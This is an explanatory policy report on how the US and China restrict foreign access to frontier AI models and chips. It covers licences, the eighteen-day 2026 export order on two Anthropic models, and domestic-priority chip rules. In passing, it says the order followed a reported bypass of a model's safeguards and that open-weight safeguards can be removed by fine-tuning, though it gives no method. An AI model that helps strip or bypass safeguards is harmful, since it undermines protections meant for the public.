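# Conditions that producing countries place on foreign access to frontier AI

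## How countries obtain frontier AI and where a producing state can restrict it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of firms build them, nearly all in the United States or China, and a similarly small number of suppliers provide the specialised chips that run them. A producing country is one whose firms make frontier models or the chips they need, while an importing country relies on models or chips from elsewhere. A producing country's government can restrict supply, and both main producers moved to do so in 2026. The United States issued three rules on AI chip exports and barred foreigners from two American models for eighteen days, and China drafted export controls on AI technology.

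### What each producer controls

A trained model consists of model weights, the numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they also have compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI. A country without its own frontier developers must either acquire both or rent them together.

The United States is strong in both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, and Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading chips. Taiwan's TSMC has "almost a monopoly" on manufacturing those chips, according to the data scientist Daswin De Silva in Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. But the US government also claims control over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. When the Commerce Department rewrote its chip controls in November 2026,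 it kept that rule's worldwide reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the change, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

China's strength lies in open-weight models, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish for anyone to download. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that these models were widely used around the world, and warned that the Chinese government's support for open release, which had helped a good deal, might not last. Beijing has much less to withhold in chips. American controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits those controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese firms are finding workarounds.

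### Four routes to a frontier model

**Hosted access.** The user sends a request over the internet, through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API, a connection that lets one program call another), and the supplier's machines send back the output. The weights stay on those machines. The supplier can cut off an account or a whole country at any time, and its government can order it to. A cutoff can take effect within hours. In June 2026, a US order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and shortly after midnight Fortune (2026) reported that the two models named in the order were off. The order covered only foreigners, but Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Americans lost access too because the company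 could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

A producing state can restore access to a hosted model as easily as it can cut it off. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement by letter on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign customers have no say in either decision, and they have no copy of the model to use while access is cut off.

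**Weights on a foreign cloud or server.** A supplier can also install a closed model on machines in the customer's country. A bank or ministry may want this to keep its data within the border. How fast a producing state can end the arrangement depends on who operates the machines. If the supplier runs them remotely, it can stop the model about as quickly as it could at home. If the customer runs them alone, the copy keeps working, and the state can only rely on contract terms, threaten penalties or withhold the next version. Supply is simple to resume in either case, but a stolen copy is hard to recover.

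Because of that risk, governments treat model weights more warily than hosted use. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that an adversary holding the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. A user of the hosted version can do none of this, though the article notes that hosted access may still be enough to extract sensitive technical information.

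The United States has imposed and then removed controls on this route. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the control on weights. China, by contrast, has drafted controls that cover models its companies deploy overseas but exempt use through APIs, websites and apps.

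**Downloadable weights.** When a supplier publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can use the model however they like, according to Tech Policy Press. Nobody can then take the model back, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on data they choose), according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI.

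The state can therefore restrict this route only before a model is published. It can block a release and later allow it, but it cannot reverse a release. Beijing's draft reflects this limit by excluding technology that is already public from the controls. A halt to new releases would hurt importers slowly, because they would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier with each new generation.

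A country needs chips to run downloaded models on its own soil or to train models itself. A producing state can stop shipments within days. The November 2026 rule went on public display on the 16th and took effect on the 19th, with a conditional 30-day grace period for goods already in transit. The rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying American-owned customers there.

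Chips that have already arrived keep working, and the US government has not yet tried to change that by law. When it tightened its reading of the chip rules on 31 May 2026, it told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they need not stop using, storing or servicing the chips they had "until further notice", according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The permission could therefore be withdrawn, which matters to anyone planning a data centre. The inclusion of servicing also matters, because an operator without repairs and spare parts gradually loses capacity.

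The November rule put more pressure on existing sites by giving data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat applies to their next shipment of chips. A chip embargo works mainly by stopping a country's compute from growing while other countries' compute grows, and lifting the embargo does not recover the lost time.

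### Licences, deemed exports and letters

An export licence is the government permission a seller needs to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of controlled items, specifies which destinations, uses and customers require a licence, and announces how it will judge applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome of a case-by-case review depends on the buyer and the conditions. BIS can also drop the licence requirement for a favoured buyer. In July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips.

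For chips, the line between controlled and uncontrolled is partly arithmetic. BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation:

TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000. A January 2026 rule eased licence review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The rule names Nvidia's H200 as an example, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026). The November rule's licence requirement for data centres applies once a site, or a linked group of sites, provides a combined TPP of more than 12 million to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 750 chips with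 a TPP of 16,000 would reach that total.

If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same item to the person's home country. The rules can therefore differ by nationality and location. For example, Just Security describes technical data that may go freely to a Canadian in Canada, may need a licence for a South African in the United States, and may be off limits to a Russian in Russia. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a model can bar some of the people who built it from access. The June 2026 order applied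 to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

A government can impose a licence requirement on everyone or on one firm. BIS's rule on foreign military intelligence does both. It forbids anyone to export to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries without a licence. It also allows BIS to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that a particular export needs a licence. Exporters call such a notice an is-informed letter.

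A general rule is public, so a foreign buyer can read it, comment on it and plan around it, even if it takes effect at once. The government does not publish is-informed letters, which are also quick. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they often precede a public rule. In April 2025, letters to Nvidia and AMD imposed licence requirements on chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under the earlier limits. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) says the likely purpose was to prevent stockpiling while officials worked out a new policy. A foreign customer may hear of a letter only when the supplier announces it or the service stops.

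### Which conditions reach which routes

Producing countries place three kinds of conditions on access. A licence requirement makes supply depend on government permission, which may carry terms. A limit on weight release keeps the weights with the supplier, whether the government imposes it or the company chooses it. Domestic priority requires suppliers to serve home customers before foreign ones when supply is short.

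| Route | Licence | Limit on weight release | Domestic priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Can stop service to some or all foreigners within hours | No direct effect; the weights stay with the supplier anyway | Foreign users wait, or lose service, when machines are full |
| Weights on a foreign server | Can block new copies; weaker against a copy the customer runs | Closes the route | Little effect if the host has its own chips |
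| Downloadable weights | Works only before publication | Stops future releases, not past ones | No effect; users supply their own compute |
| Chips | Stops new shipments; chips already delivered keep working | Does not apply | Foreign buyers get what home buyers leave, or a fixed share |

One measure can belong to two families. The January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), offers case-by-case licences for sales of mid-range chips to China but gives American customers priority. Under the Federal Register text, sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and the seller must not divert factory capacity from them.

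An importing country can also use the table to see roughly where it is exposed. A country that uses only hosted models depends every day on a foreign supplier and a foreign government. One that runs downloaded models on chips it already owns could lose access to new models and new chips and still have working AI for at least some years, though it would not have the best.

### Five positions on how to use these powers

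Some argue that a producing state should withhold a model from foreigners when its capabilities are dangerous, for instance in cyberattacks, even if there is compute to spare. Others argue that when compute is as scarce as it was in 2026, a government should make sure that its own hospitals, firms and laboratories get access first.

A third view is that a producing country should export widely on negotiated terms, so that other countries build on its technology and accept its security rules in return. BIS (2026) declared a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" in the same announcement that tightened the rules on remote access to chips. A narrower form of export is to sell access to a model but keep its weights, which brings in foreign revenue and leaves the supplier able to switch the model off.

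Importers worry that a producing state can restrict their access to AI, and they want guarantees that access will last. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that the brief shutoff of American models has made Europe want its own AI more, and that the United States could ease the fear.

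## The case for withholding dangerous capabilities from foreign users

A model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful for both defending and attacking networks. Supporters of withholding treat such a model as a security asset. Whoever has it first gets a head start, which shrinks as rivals build or steal something similar. Supporters argue that a government responsible for national defence should use that time to fix its own country's systems, and should decide who gets access next.

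In September 2026, the White House asked developers to let the US government test new models before British government testers did. A senior administration official defended the request to Politico, saying the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said the government asked this of developers "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

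The argument supports treating some foreign users differently from others. An ally should only have to wait until American engineers have patched the worst vulnerabilities, while a hostile intelligence service should never get the model. The United States treated all foreign users alike when it first used the power in June 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. That announcement began the process that led to the June executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies test the model, through Project Glasswing.

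President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He wrote that advanced AI strengthens the country but brings "new national security considerations". He gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joined the framework could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help the government choose those partners.

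Those 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer. The defenders Trump named in the order were American: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He did not mention allies. He also specified that the framework must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

The scheme was weak because developers could decline to join. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. By the time that analysis appeared in July, the government had already used a much stronger tool.

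### The June order, day by day

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Officials had learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that evening that the letter contained no detailed explanation of the security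 concern.

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials said Anthropic had left them little choice. One described the controls to Politico as "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had spent the weeks before launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others.

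Accounts of what caused the order differ. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people trace it to Anthropic sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If they are right, officials were worried about foreign access from the start, and the safeguards on a consumer product mattered less.

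On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 remained. More than 100 American organisations could now use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" (quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*).

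On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests.

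When the licence requirement ended, foreign customers regained access only to Fable 5. Mythos 5, the most capable version, remained limited to approved American organisations even though no formal export control applied. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including international ones.

### From orders to requests

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. It had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open one. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

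Officials also approved early access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The staged launch held back American customers as well as foreign ones and lasted less than two weeks. But a foreign company seeking early access now needed approval from officials in Washington who had published no criteria.

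OpenAI agreed to all this without an order. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic showed every developer what might happen if it refused, so the scheme is voluntary "in name only". HSF Kramer advised clients that staying out of the review carries a serious risk of sudden export controls. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. OpenAI may have agreed to avoid similar action, but that is an inference, and it may have had other reasons. Still, its agreement and the action against Anthropic were only two weeks apart, and the government had used a stronger measure against Anthropic than anything in the executive order.

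The review framework was due on 1 August. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), White House officials said on 3 August that they had finished it, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went through it at a closed meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Advisers told them that the review would not cover open-weight models for now, according to 高.

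That exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument for withholding. Nobody can recall published weights, so an early review would be most useful for open-weight models. The exemption makes more sense if no American open-weight model is near the threshold yet, but outsiders cannot check this because the threshold is classified.

In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The request about British testers came later that month. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. By late September, Anthropic had withheld the newer Mythos 5.1 from the institute and described that model as available only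 to a set of US organisations.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Two days later the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders could not tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In late October a White House task force under Jay Clayton was still working out how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). British officials therefore had no public rule that month to show that the request would not return.

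The administration has not settled on a single approach. The request about British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A week later its head, Sean Cairncross, publicly warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). Officials may see no contradiction, because a private request creates no rule and they can withdraw it in a day. That flexibility also makes it hard for anyone abroad to plan.

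### Whether the restriction reduces the risk

Withholding a model only helps if attackers cannot get the same assistance elsewhere. In tests after the June order, Anthropic found that several less capable models could match what Fable 5 had done in the report that alarmed officials. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to an American supplier would not cover. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

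If Anthropic's finding is right, the order did not improve security and pushed users towards models that no American authority can monitor or switch off. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) draws that conclusion and recommends that officials show a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models before they restrict a closed American model.

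Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted the controls lifted, so its results deserve some caution. The company says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the government, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But that finding does not settle whether other models were equally capable. The government published no evidence against Anthropic's account, so outsiders have mainly Anthropic's side of the case.

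However, the finding covers only what one report showed about Fable 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official could accept all of the company's test results and still want to control who uses Mythos 5. The objection is therefore strong against the order on Fable 5, but much weaker against the limits on Mythos 5 that remained after the order ended.

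The policy analyst Leicht, replying to critics in *Locked Down*, argues that wide access has caused little harm so far only because dangerous models have not yet spread. He expects bad actors and careless developers to obtain highly capable systems eventually, and thinks governments will not tolerate it. This is a forecast of how governments will react, and it could come true even if restrictions work badly. It explains why officials might prefer to practise restricting access before they badly need to.

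#### What defenders lost

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group specifically so that they could defend computer systems, and the order cut off their access for two weeks. The 26 June exemption solved this problem for American operators of critical infrastructure, but it did not help foreign operators, such as a hospital in Lisbon that runs the same software as one in Ohio.

A supporter of withholding can answer, in part, that foreign users can receive the fixes without having access to the model. In the executive order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that works with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches. Once an American team has fixed a widely used program, foreign users can install the update too. That does little for software that a foreign bank or power company wrote for itself, which nobody in the United States is likely to scan. This gap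 matters more the longer foreign defenders wait for access, especially if attackers get comparable tools from another supplier in the meantime.

#### The trouble with sorting by nationality

The June letter separated Americans from foreigners, so on paper an American criminal could keep using Fable 5 while a British bank's security team could not. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the people who build and maintain Anthropic's models are foreign nationals, and its analysts think it would be nearly impossible to enforce such a distinction quickly on a mass-market service. A capable foreign intelligence service would probably not register under its own name, and could borrow or steal an American account instead.

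The government's stated reason covered fewer users than its order did. The order was based partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives factual grounds for concern about those users, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. Whether the order was lawful is a separate question, and one of Anthropic's customers has taken it to court.

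Officials can answer that they had hours to act and used the law they had. Mayer Brown similarly points out that the June letter does not rule out more carefully targeted controls later. The second letter did move away from the nationality test, clearing foreign employees who worked for Anthropic or an approved organisation. Vetting an organisation takes longer than checking a passport, but it is much more relevant to the main concern, which is what someone will do with the model.

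Nationality may still return as a test, because it will be easier to apply next time. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship. In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. With nationality checks in place, a second order could cut off only foreigners, which would remove much of the domestic pressure to settle.

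#### Doubts about motive

Some critics accept that governments need such a power but distrust how the US government used it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which HSF Kramer describes as a response to the company's attempts to put guardrails on its technology. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and asks whether a report about GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order.

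None of this proves retaliation. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics on this subject, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The two sides largely agree that a state may sometimes withhold a model, but they disagree about who must show what, and to whom, before it does.

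### Steps between doing nothing and shutting down

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for a middle path. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency that would match the remedy to the threat. The last column below is an inference about what each step would mean for a customer abroad.

| What reviewers find | Remedy | Likely effect on a foreign customer |
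|---|---|---|
| A narrow bypass of the safeguards | A patch and monitoring | Service continues, with more refused requests |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging | May have to prove who they are or accept closer monitoring |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | Probably loses access unless on an approved list |
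| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | Loses access at once |

Under Rasser's plan, a credible and acute threat would start a 72-hour emergency review. The agency could then issue a temporary order and would have to publish a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

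Three days is very short for examining a frontier model, since developers spend months testing their own. Rasser answers that reviewers would only have to check one specific claim and would already know the model from a 30-day review before its release. But doing both reviews well requires a well-equipped agency. CAISI, which he would build on, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. Without that money, a 72-hour review could easily become another hurried judgement on a company's unverified report.

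The Atlantic Council proposes stricter limits on officials. It wants public criteria for restricting a model and would require a written CAISI finding before the export-control office could take any enforcement action. Before suspending public access to a widely used model, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of broad and ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

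The expiry date would not have shortened the June shutdown, which ended after eighteen days. The required finding would have mattered far more. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result, so officials would probably have struggled to document harm already under way. Critics of the June order see that as a good reason to adopt the rule, but supporters of withholding would see a serious flaw, because they want to act before an attack happens. Rasser's test of a credible and acute threat allows preventive action, but it gives more discretion to the officials who apply it.

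A shared severity scale would help under either plan. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a reported bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first measure includes the comparison that the Center for Data Innovation wants the government to make. The drafters intend the scale mainly to guide companies' responses, and it would not bind officials.

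Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that worry them, the Commerce Department could use existing export rules to publish a control in its temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers and their foreign customers would then know what is restricted.

Other proposals would move the decision to before release. Third Way argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, has compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A review before launch would keep customers from suddenly losing a service they depend on. It could also delay every important release, and Lawfare reports that even some supporters of regulation fear such licensing would hold back American developers in competition with China. Rasser thinks the delay would be modest because his proposed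 review would run largely alongside the testing that developers already do.

Most of these plans would protect American developers from their own government, and foreign users would benefit only indirectly. Foreign users could learn from a public threshold or a written finding why they had lost access, but they would have no say in the decision. Rasser goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security evaluations. If that worked, the US government might accept a British review, and British testers would have less reason to wait in line.

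## The case for serving home users first when compute is short

The argument for domestic priority depends on scarcity, unlike the case for withholding dangerous models. When chips are short, selling one abroad leaves one fewer for buyers at home. Supporters think that firms, universities and laboratories in the producing country should not have to wait while domestic suppliers fill foreign orders, especially orders from rivals.

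Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and the idea's main sponsor in Congress, introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act) with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in 2025. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), and said chipmakers should not export to China or other adversaries while Americans still wanted the same chips. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) made a similar case for a later bill, arguing that US firms should not have to wait behind customers in "countries of concern".

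The American proposals are aimed mainly at China, although scarcity alone gives no reason to treat a buyer in Shenzhen differently from one in Munich. Their supporters also want to preserve the American lead in computing power, which would remain a reason to limit sales to China if the shortage ended. FDD Action quotes Lin Junyang, an Alibaba AI lead, who acknowledged that the US advantage in compute may be "one to two orders of magnitude".

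### The shortage in 2026

The shortage reached paying customers in March. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users of Anthropic's Claude hitting their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other work. Several leading developers told him they feared they had not spent enough on compute.

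Chip rents rose as well. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the increase for Nvidia's H100 at 40%. By April, the newer Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in 60 days (Tunguz, 2026, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*). The H100 went on sale in 2022 and should have been getting cheaper, but its rent rose another 22% in the month to 7 September, to $3.28 an hour (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The H100's rent swings a good deal from week to week. Still, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

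Supply was growing quickly by then. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter it announced in November, up 110% in a year. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the company's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, but Nvidia was clearly shipping far more computing power than a year earlier. Rents were rising in the autumn anyway, so demand had at least kept up. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029.

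These figures are good evidence of a shortage, but they do not show that foreign orders caused it. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Scientific American that the bottlenecks include memory, gas turbines and the reluctance of chip manufacturers to build factories before they have customers. Domestic priority helps only those home buyers who are held back by a lack of chips. A company that has chips but no electricity gains nothing when the government stops a shipment to Shanghai.

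### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The United States already has one home-first rule in force, the one that BIS issued on 15 January 2026 for sales to China and Macau. Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, it requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and AMD's MI325X qualifies as well as Nvidia's H200. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must show four things about supply at home:

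- The United States has enough of the product.
- The exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of the company's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- The exporter will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau is "no more than 50 percent" of the TPP of the same chip shipped to customers for use in the United States, counting from the chip's American launch to the date of the application.

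The cap allows China one H200 for every two that American customers have bought, because it is set at half the total TPP of the American purchases and all H200s have the same TPP. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. At a TPP of roughly 16,000 each, those chips add up to about 27.2 billion. Half of that is 13.6 billion, or 850,000 H200s for China.

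Adding the MI325X brings the CNAS total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. If officials licensed every type of chip that newly qualifies, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS expects Chinese factories to make the equivalent of only about 390,000 H200s in 2026, though this figure averages two forecasts that differ widely.

The cap is a poor measure of scarcity because it counts past sales. American buyers had largely switched to newer chips by 2025, but the H200s they bought in 2024 still allow more exports now, however long the wait for Blackwells is. Any protection for American customers has to come from the promises about delays and factory capacity.

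Those promises are strictly worded, but CNAS thinks exporters cannot credibly make them. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the Blackwell chips that Americans are waiting for. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, had sold its whole output through 2026. An exporter could honestly make the promise if it already had finished H200s and no American buyers for them, but would find that much harder if it had to order new ones.

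Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported in November that documents showed the administration nevertheless approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies. If the licences for those sales went through the January rule, officials accepted exporters' assurances about American supply during a shortage. The government has a financial interest in approving exports, since it takes a 25% fee on H200 and MI325X sales to China. Approval does not guarantee delivery, as Chinese customs authorities were reportedly telling agents in January that H200s could not enter the country.

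The rule does not protect buyers in allied countries. CNAS points out that exporters must certify only that Americans will not face shortages. An exporter could therefore make a Japanese or German buyer wait longer because of a Chinese order without breaking any of these conditions.

### The GAIN AI Act

Banks and Warren wanted to put a stronger version of home priority into law. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), their amendment in the Congressional Record, would require companies to offer advanced chips to Americans before selling them to a country of concern. The seller would have to publish the price and quantity on a government portal and wait at least 15 business days. Any American buyer could request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have to give that buyer priority.

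The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, that it could foresee no such backlog or loss of production capacity for Americans, and that it was not offering foreigners better terms. If the seller could not certify all three, the government would have to refuse the licence. The backlog condition matters more than the right of first refusal because it would in effect ban these exports during a shortage, when American orders for comparable chips are outstanding.

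Reports differed on which countries would come second. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described the first version as putting Americans ahead of European and British buyers too. The amendment text is narrower and creates three tiers:

| Buyer's country | Licence needed? | Must Americans come first? |
|---|---|---|
| In Country Groups A:4, A:5 or A:6, which include most US allies | No | No |
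| Neither in those groups nor of concern | Yes | No |
| Under a comprehensive US arms embargo, or a "country of concern" | Yes | Yes |

The text defines a country of concern as one that the Director of National Intelligence judges to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries, including China, that face the certification requirement. A government that let China open a listening post could therefore fall to the back of the queue for American chips.

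The Senate included the measure in the version of the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025, but the House version did not contain it. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had already urged senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). In December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that the final text would probably omit it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the measure was left out after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed.

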